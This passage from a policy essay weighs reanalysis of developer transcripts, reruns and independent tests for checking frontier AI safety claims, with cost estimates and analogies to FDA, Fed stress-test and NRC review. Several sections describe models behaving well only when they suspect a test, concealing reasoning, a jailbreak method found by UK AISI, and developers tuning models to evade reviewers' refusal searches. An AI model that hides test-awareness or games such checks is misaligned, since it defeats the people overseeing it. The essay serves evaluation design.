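| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Most of these windows were much shorter. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

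A reviewer could save some time by spending more to run attempts in parallel. If each of the 68 Erdős problems ran to the 72-hour limit, they would take 204 days one after another but three days all at once. Spending more wouldn't shorten a single attempt in this way, so a reviewer with three working days would have no time to fix a fault and start again. An eight-week laboratory trial would not fit into any window in the table.

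Reviewers can build the harness and recruit graders before they get access to the model, and they can read transcripts after their access ends. Late findings are less useful, but the developer can still respond by restricting the model if it runs only on the developer's own computers and people haven't already downloaded it.

Releases also come close together. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report that UK AISI assessed 30 models over two years, or about 15 a year. A team that assessed one model at a time and spent 20 business days on each would need 60 weeks to get through a year's models. The gaps between releases are also uneven. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic published system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

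### What drug review costs

For the year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit a drug application that needs clinical data, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It then pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five per application. The agency can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug, and it normally charges none for rare-disease drugs.

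Application fees supply only 20% of the programme's fee revenue and annual product fees supply the other 80%, according to a notice in the Federal Register, so the application fee is not the cost of reviewing one drug. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base revenue for the year at about $1.5 billion before adjustments for inflation and other factors. That money supports the whole programme, not just reanalysis.

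The fee also doesn't pay for clinical trials, which the company has already run at its own expense. A reviewer who reruns an AI test does something the FDA almost never attempts.

The FDA also has about a year to review a drug with a new active ingredient, compared with the four weeks in the EU Code. It has permanent specialists too. Six of the ten divisions in its Office of Biostatistics concentrate on particular groups of diseases, so the statistician who checks a heart drug is likely to have seen other heart trials. An AI institute would need similar depth in biology, chemistry, hacking and AI research, and most of those experts could also work for the developers.

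### Three levels of effort

The invented test can show what a reviewer would spend at three levels of effort. All figures below are assumptions, including $125 an hour for skilled staff.

At the lowest level, she rereads 300 of the 2,000 transcripts, at half an hour each, and has an AI model read all of them. A 100-step transcript contains about 100,000 tokens, so the full set contains about 200 million and costs about $1,000 to read at $5 per million tokens. This is cheaper than running the evaluation because the AI reader processes each transcript once, whereas the tested model had to reprocess its history at every step.

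At the middle level, she reruns 40 of the 200 tasks with ten attempts each. At the highest level, she reruns all 200 and recruits a new human comparison group. At both levels, experts check a fifth of the answers.

| Cost for one test | Reread a sample | Rerun a fifth of the tasks | Reproduce everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | $1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Test computers | None | $2,000 | $10,000 |
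| Engineers | $5,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Readers and graders | $18,750 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Human comparison group | None | None | $375,000 |
| Secure facilities | $5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$29,750** | **$107,000** | **$550,000** |

AI model use accounts for less than a tenth of the cost in every column, so token prices are not the main obstacle at any level. Engineers and secure facilities cost the same whether the reviewer reruns 40 tasks or 200, so cutting the tasks by four fifths saves less than two fifths of the $175,000 that a full rerun would cost without the human comparison group.

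A system card covers dozens of tests. Suppose the reviewer picks the 20 most important, each similar to the invented example, and uses the same secure facilities for all of them.

| For 20 tests | Reread samples | Rerun a fifth of the tasks | Reproduce everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per model | $500,000 | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| Cost for 15 models a year | $7.5 million | $18 million | $151 million |
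| Staff needed to finish one model in 20 business days | 24 | 45 | 65, plus 375 test-takers |

Rereading and selective reruns would each cost less per model than the FDA's application fee, while reproducing everything would cost more than twice that fee. But finding enough staff would be harder than finding the money. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit, and rereading one model's tests would occupy about a quarter of a unit that size for a month. Finishing the same rereading in three working days would take almost 160 people.

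### Who would pay

An institute could probably reread the logs on its ordinary budget, or an auditor could include the work in her fee. The developer would pay to store and organise the logs.

The developer can supply the computing for reruns. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors through direct payment, free use of its models or both, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money. Free use of a model costs the developer less than the list price, but it also lets the developer limit the size of the test. The developer and reviewer should therefore agree on the number of tokens before the reviewer sees any results, including a reserve for following up unexpected results.

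Reproducing every evaluation would probably require a levy on developers or a shared public fund. The FDA's annual fees are a useful precedent because they bring in money even when few applications arrive. An AI reviewer would need that steady income because it has to hire and train specialists before a model is ready to test. A flat fee would burden small developers most, so an AI levy would need waivers similar to the FDA's.

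Reviewers could also avoid paying for the same work several times. Hugging Face describes developers, academics, auditors and journalists each paying for overlapping runs of the same benchmarks, then publishing little more than an average score. If the first to run a benchmark shared its full logs in a common format, the others could reanalyse them and spend their own money on a different test.

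## Reanalysis compared with new independent tests

Rereading a developer's transcripts leaves a reviewer less time to design her own test. The better use of her time depends on what has gone wrong, because the two methods catch different faults.

### Which method catches which fault

In the table, "indirectly" means that the reviewer's result may contradict the developer's without showing why.

| Fault | Summary | Reanalysis | Rerun | Independent test |
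|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | Only if published figures conflict | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Favourable analysis choices | Only if disclosed | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Omitted runs | No | Only with a list of every run | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Fabricated records | Rarely | Sometimes | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Faulty scorer | No | Yes | Not with the same scorer | Indirectly |
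| Weak elicitation | Sometimes, from the settings | Signs of it | No | Yes, if the reviewer's is stronger |
| Missing test | Yes, with a checklist | No better than the summary | No better than the summary | Yes, and it fills the gap |
| Model that behaves differently under test | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes, with deep access |

A reviewer who knows which tests to expect can tell from a summary, such as a system card, that one is missing. Transcripts don't help her do this, because none exist for a test that nobody ran.

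Rerunning an evaluation is a poor way to detect a faulty scorer. If the scorer rejects correct answers, it will reject them again, and the reviewer will get the same low score as the developer. She may then trust the score more than before, even though it is still wrong.

New tests are better than reanalysis at exposing fabricated records. A careful forger can write transcripts that match the reported score, but cannot control what the model does when someone else runs it. A rerun could produce a very different score, though a different harness could also cause this. The reviewer also has to know that the developer has given her the right model. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at their two lower assurance levels are less likely to detect deliberate deception than honest mistakes. For the highest level, they propose tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several audit teams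 that the developer did not choose.

The hardest fault to catch is good behaviour that appears only when a model suspects a test. The model sometimes mentions the suspicion in its written reasoning, so rereading transcripts can help. But Apollo Research cites work in which Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal states into words. The translations showed signs that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, although the model never wrote this down.

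A new test doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the model may suspect that it is being tested again. When Anthropic suppressed the internal states linked to this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress these states too. An independent test with that access could catch behaviour that neither the transcripts nor an ordinary rerun would show.

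### What reanalysis can do that a new test cannot

The best argument for reanalysis is that it lets reviewers check work they could never repeat. Few outsiders could have retrained gpt-oss as OpenAI did, and a government institute is unlikely to recruit 153 novices for every new model.

Reanalysis also shows what evidence the developer had. Suppose a model writes a working cyberattack in 3 of a developer's 200 runs, and the developer reports that it found no such ability. If the true rate is 1.5%, a reviewer who runs 50 new tests has a 47% chance of seeing no successes (0.985^50). If she reads all 200 transcripts, she should find the three successes. She will also know that the developer had the evidence when it made its claim, which matters if a regulator is considering a fine.

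These advantages are much smaller if the developer's records are complete but its test was poor. Suppose a developer gives its model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 12, which is below the developer's threshold for concern of 20. The reviewer receives every transcript and finds no scoring mistakes, but notices that 40 of the failed attempts ended because the model ran out of tokens.

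With more tokens, the model might have solved any number of those 40 tasks, so its score could be anywhere from 12 to 52. It needs only eight more successes to reach the threshold, and the transcripts cannot show whether it would have got them.

The reviewer therefore repeats the 40 tasks with ten times as many tokens, and the model solves 15 of them, raising its total from 12 to 27. Retrying only the tasks a model failed can raise its score but never lower it, so she also repeats the 40 tasks with the original limit to separate the effect of the extra tokens from luck. If the model then solves only one or two, most of the improvement came from the extra tokens.

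By reanalysing the evidence, the reviewer found the weakness and learned which tasks to repeat, but she could measure its effect only with new runs. If all 100 tasks had involved breaking into a single computer, while the real danger was an attack that spreads through a network, repeating them would not have helped. An expert might have noticed the gap from the task list, but the reviewer would have needed a new test to find out whether the model could carry out such an attack.

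### What a new test can do that reanalysis cannot

Independent testers can choose their own questions and use stronger elicitation than the developer did. OpenAI reports that UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, using a harness that the institute's experts built themselves. The harness reused a trick for getting past the safeguards from one message to the next. The experts found a single method that produced prohibited content across the malicious requests in the test. Rereading OpenAI's transcripts could not have revealed that method if OpenAI had never tried it.

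This example also shows how hard it is to be fully independent. UK AISI chose the method of attack but not all of the questions, because OpenAI had supplied the malicious requests. The experts also used OpenAI's coding software, Codex, to build their harness.

Independent testers can also elicit a model's capabilities poorly, because they often have less time with it than the developer and know less about how to get the best from it. A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous has still shown that it can, but a failed attempt is much less informative. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if performance is still improving when they reach the limit of what they can feasibly try.

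Independent tests are therefore better at disproving a claim that a model is safe than at confirming one. To confirm such a claim, the reviewer should use the strongest attempt anyone has made to draw out the ability, which may well be the developer's. She needs the developer's records to judge how strong that attempt was.

She may also need the developer's permission to publish her results, even if she designed and ran the test freely. Contract extracts that OpenAI released in 2025 require outside evaluators to get its written approval before publishing their work. The contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything the evaluator creates by using those models. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

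### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, combines a company's records with a test of its own design. The test checks whether large banks have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to survive a severe recession. Nobody can put a real bank through a recession as an experiment, so the Fed designs a hypothetical one and calculates how much capital each bank would lose.

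Barr (2025) explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that banks supply detailed data on their loans and other assets, and the Fed uses its own models to estimate most of the losses. Michael Barr is a Fed governor who used to lead its supervision of banks, so he is partly defending a system he ran.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) lists 21 models that together project each bank's capital over nine quarters. The Fed holds that its projections should be independent of the banks' own. It also assumes that a bank keeps the same assets throughout, so a bank cannot pass by promising to lend less in a recession. The Fed acknowledges that its models miss some features of individual banks because it applies simple, consistent methods to all of them. The largest banks must also run their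 own stress tests, which gives supervisors another set of estimates.

The results affect how much capital a bank must hold. Suppose a bank starts with capital equal to 12% of its risk-adjusted assets, and the Fed projects that this would fall to a low of 8.6%. The Fed adds the 3.4-point drop to a year of planned dividends, say 0.4 points, and requires a buffer of 3.8% on top of the basic minimum. If a more generous model put the low at 9.6%, the buffer would be 2.8%. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-adjusted assets, that would reduce the required capital by $10 billion.

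In the first test, in 2009, regulators found that 10 of 19 large financial companies needed to raise a total of $75 billion. They examined the banks' data and modelling assumptions instead of accepting their loss estimates. Nine of the ten raised the money privately within six months. According to Barr, confidence in the banks recovered after the results came out, though the government's promise of support also helped. His account does not show how many of the ten would have passed on their own figures, so it provides no basis for estimating how often the regulators changed a bank's conclusion.

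### Opposite criticisms of the Fed

Banks complained that the Fed's stress test models were too secret, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. One of the groups that sued, quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, blamed flawed models and a lack of transparency for unnecessary swings in capital requirements. Some Fed governors agreed that the process needed more scrutiny, and Stephen Miran called the test "obscure since inception", according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

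In 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models in full and to invite public comments each year on its scenarios and on any important changes to the models. It expected outsiders to find improvements and banks to plan better.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that publishing the stress test's models for comment would weaken the test. He expected banks to buy assets whose risks the models underestimate. He also expected them to object to anything that raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about anything that lowered them, so each round of comments would push the requirements down.

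Barr also pointed out that changes to three groups of models would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to roughly $115 billion. The Fed presented changes to its revenue model as largely offsetting this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model would rely on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and costs, which gives banks a reason to make them more optimistic.

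In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected to a plan to freeze banks' capital buffers at old levels instead of updating them with the 2026 stress test results. Barr thought the consultation was already making the tests stagnate.

The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the changes on 30 September by a vote of 6 to 1, with Barr dissenting (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Starting in 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes together to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report). The trade groups told a court on 3 December that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing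 Suit After Overhaul*).

It is too early to tell whether Barr's predictions about the new rules will come true, but he has a good example of banks gaming the older, less open tests. In the late 2010s, some banks bought cheap, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but offered little real protection, because renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive as a recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem.

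### Confirmatory calculations for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, faces a similar difficulty because nobody can test a working reactor by causing a serious accident. The company instead calculates how its reactor would behave, and NRC staff check selected parts of that analysis with their own calculations.

Suppose a company calculates that the metal casing around the fuel would reach 1,900°F after a leak of cooling water, and the limit is 2,200°F. If the staff calculate 1,960°F, the figures differ but both are well below the limit. If the staff calculate 2,250°F, they have to find out which assumption explains the difference. They can save effort by concentrating on the accidents with the smallest safety margins.

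A second calculation is most useful if the staff choose their own methods and assumptions. If they accept a wrong figure from the company for how much water a pump delivers, both calculations could agree and still be wrong. The Fed's calculations have the same weakness if a bank supplies bad data. A reviewer of AI models has an advantage because she can often run the model herself.

### A combined design for AI

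Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI. In an audit at their second level, AAL-2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the developer's tests to check that the developer ran them as described. The auditor also receives samples of the developer's logs and tries to draw out dangerous behaviour in ways that go beyond standard tests. Brundage and colleagues thought such audits could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreeing on methods.

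An audit at that level would take months, which is longer than most outside evaluators get with a model before its release.

A reviewer could combine the methods in four steps.

| Step | Where to use it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the summary with a checklist | All tests | Find missing tests |
| Rescore a random sample of records | All tests | Find scoring errors, refusals and broken runs |
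| Rerun the test | Decisive tests and a few chosen at random | Find results that do not hold up |
| Design an independent test | Missing or weak tests | Find abilities the developer did not look for |

A test is decisive if a different result would change the conclusion. If a model scores 14% and the threshold is 15%, a small correction could change the conclusion. If it scores 2%, the reviewer can usually spend her time elsewhere, unless the transcripts show that the model made few real attempts at the task. EMA's pilot likewise supported reserving deeper analysis for complex or contested drugs.

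The random choices matter because a developer can often guess which tests a reviewer will consider decisive. Suppose a system card has 20 tests, four of which have serious faults, and the reviewer can rerun five. If she picks all five at random, she has a 72% chance of including at least one of the four. But if only one test is faulty, her chance of including it is 25%, which is too low if the whole safety claim depends on that test. She could instead rerun the three most decisive tests and choose the other two at random.

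Under the earlier cost assumptions, rereading samples from all 20 tests and rerunning a fifth of the tasks in five of them would cost about $830,000 per model. The independent tests would cost extra. If the reviewer set aside money for these tests at the start, the rereading could not use it up.

The reviewer's level of access can limit the last two steps. Apollo Research recommends giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access that the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. Without such a rule, the developer could run its best test with tools the reviewer lacks, who could then neither repeat the test nor design a better one.

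### Depending on the developer's framing

One objection to reanalysis is that reviewers gradually learn to see the product as the developer does. Someone who spends weeks with a developer's tasks, scores and categories may stop asking whether they were the right ones. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that audits can easily focus on what is easiest to examine instead of what is most dangerous. A developer might have a well-documented public model and a riskier internal one, and an accurate audit of the public model could mislead people about the internal one.

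The Fed's proposed revenue model shows that a test can lack independence even when the reviewer designed it. Something similar could happen in AI, where OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex. The advice is useful because evaluators who ignored it might underestimate the models. But if every evaluator followed it, they could all miss the same ability that OpenAI had missed.

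Before she opens the developer's files, the reviewer can guard against this by writing down how the model might cause harm and what evidence would reassure her. She can then compare her list with the developer's tests. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only validating those the company selected. A second team that never sees the developer's results could design the independent tests.

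These precautions reduce the problem but do not remove it, because both teams still need information from the developer. Relying on summaries would be worse, because a summary contains the developer's framing and gives the reviewer much less material to challenge it with.

### Tuning to the reviewer's method

The other objection is that developers will adapt to a reviewer's method once they know it. Suppose a reviewer publishes the list of phrases she uses to find refusals in transcripts. A developer could train its model to refuse in different words, and her software would count the refusals as genuine failures. If she announces that she searches the model's reasoning for statements that it may be in a test, training might remove those statements. Apollo Research warns that safety training may already be making models better at concealing their reasoning.

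Some of the changes developers make because they expect a check are welcome. A developer that repairs its scorer for this reason has improved its evidence, just as some authors corrected their papers when an anaesthesia journal asked for their data. Adaptation is a problem when it improves the result of the check without improving the test or the model.

Keeping everything secret is a poor answer. The banks' lawsuit shows that companies will resist a method they cannot examine. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the FDA's medical officer did in his celecoxib calculations. Secrecy doesn't fully prevent gaming either, since the banks bought their recession contracts when the Fed had published only part of its method.

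A better compromise is to publish the general rules in advance, such as how the reviewer treats cheating and broken runs, while keeping secret the particular tasks and transcripts she will check. Barr makes a similar distinction between explaining how an exam works and handing out the questions. After the decision, the reviewer can show the developer what she did so it can challenge any errors. She would then need new tasks for the next model, which adds to the cost. OpenAI also recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, because a model may have seen public ones in training.

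Varying the method would help too. Under its new rules, the Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and use whichever causes the bigger loss. This should give banks less reason to prepare for only one. An AI reviewer could likewise change her search terms between reviews. Developers would still keep their records in one standard format, so she could change the analysis without asking for new files.

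The reviewer should also watch for the one-sided pressure that Barr describes. Developers have much more reason to dispute a rescoring rule that makes a model look dangerous than one that makes it look safe. If she records how much each proposed change would raise or lower past scores, she can see whether the complaints are gradually making her method more lenient.
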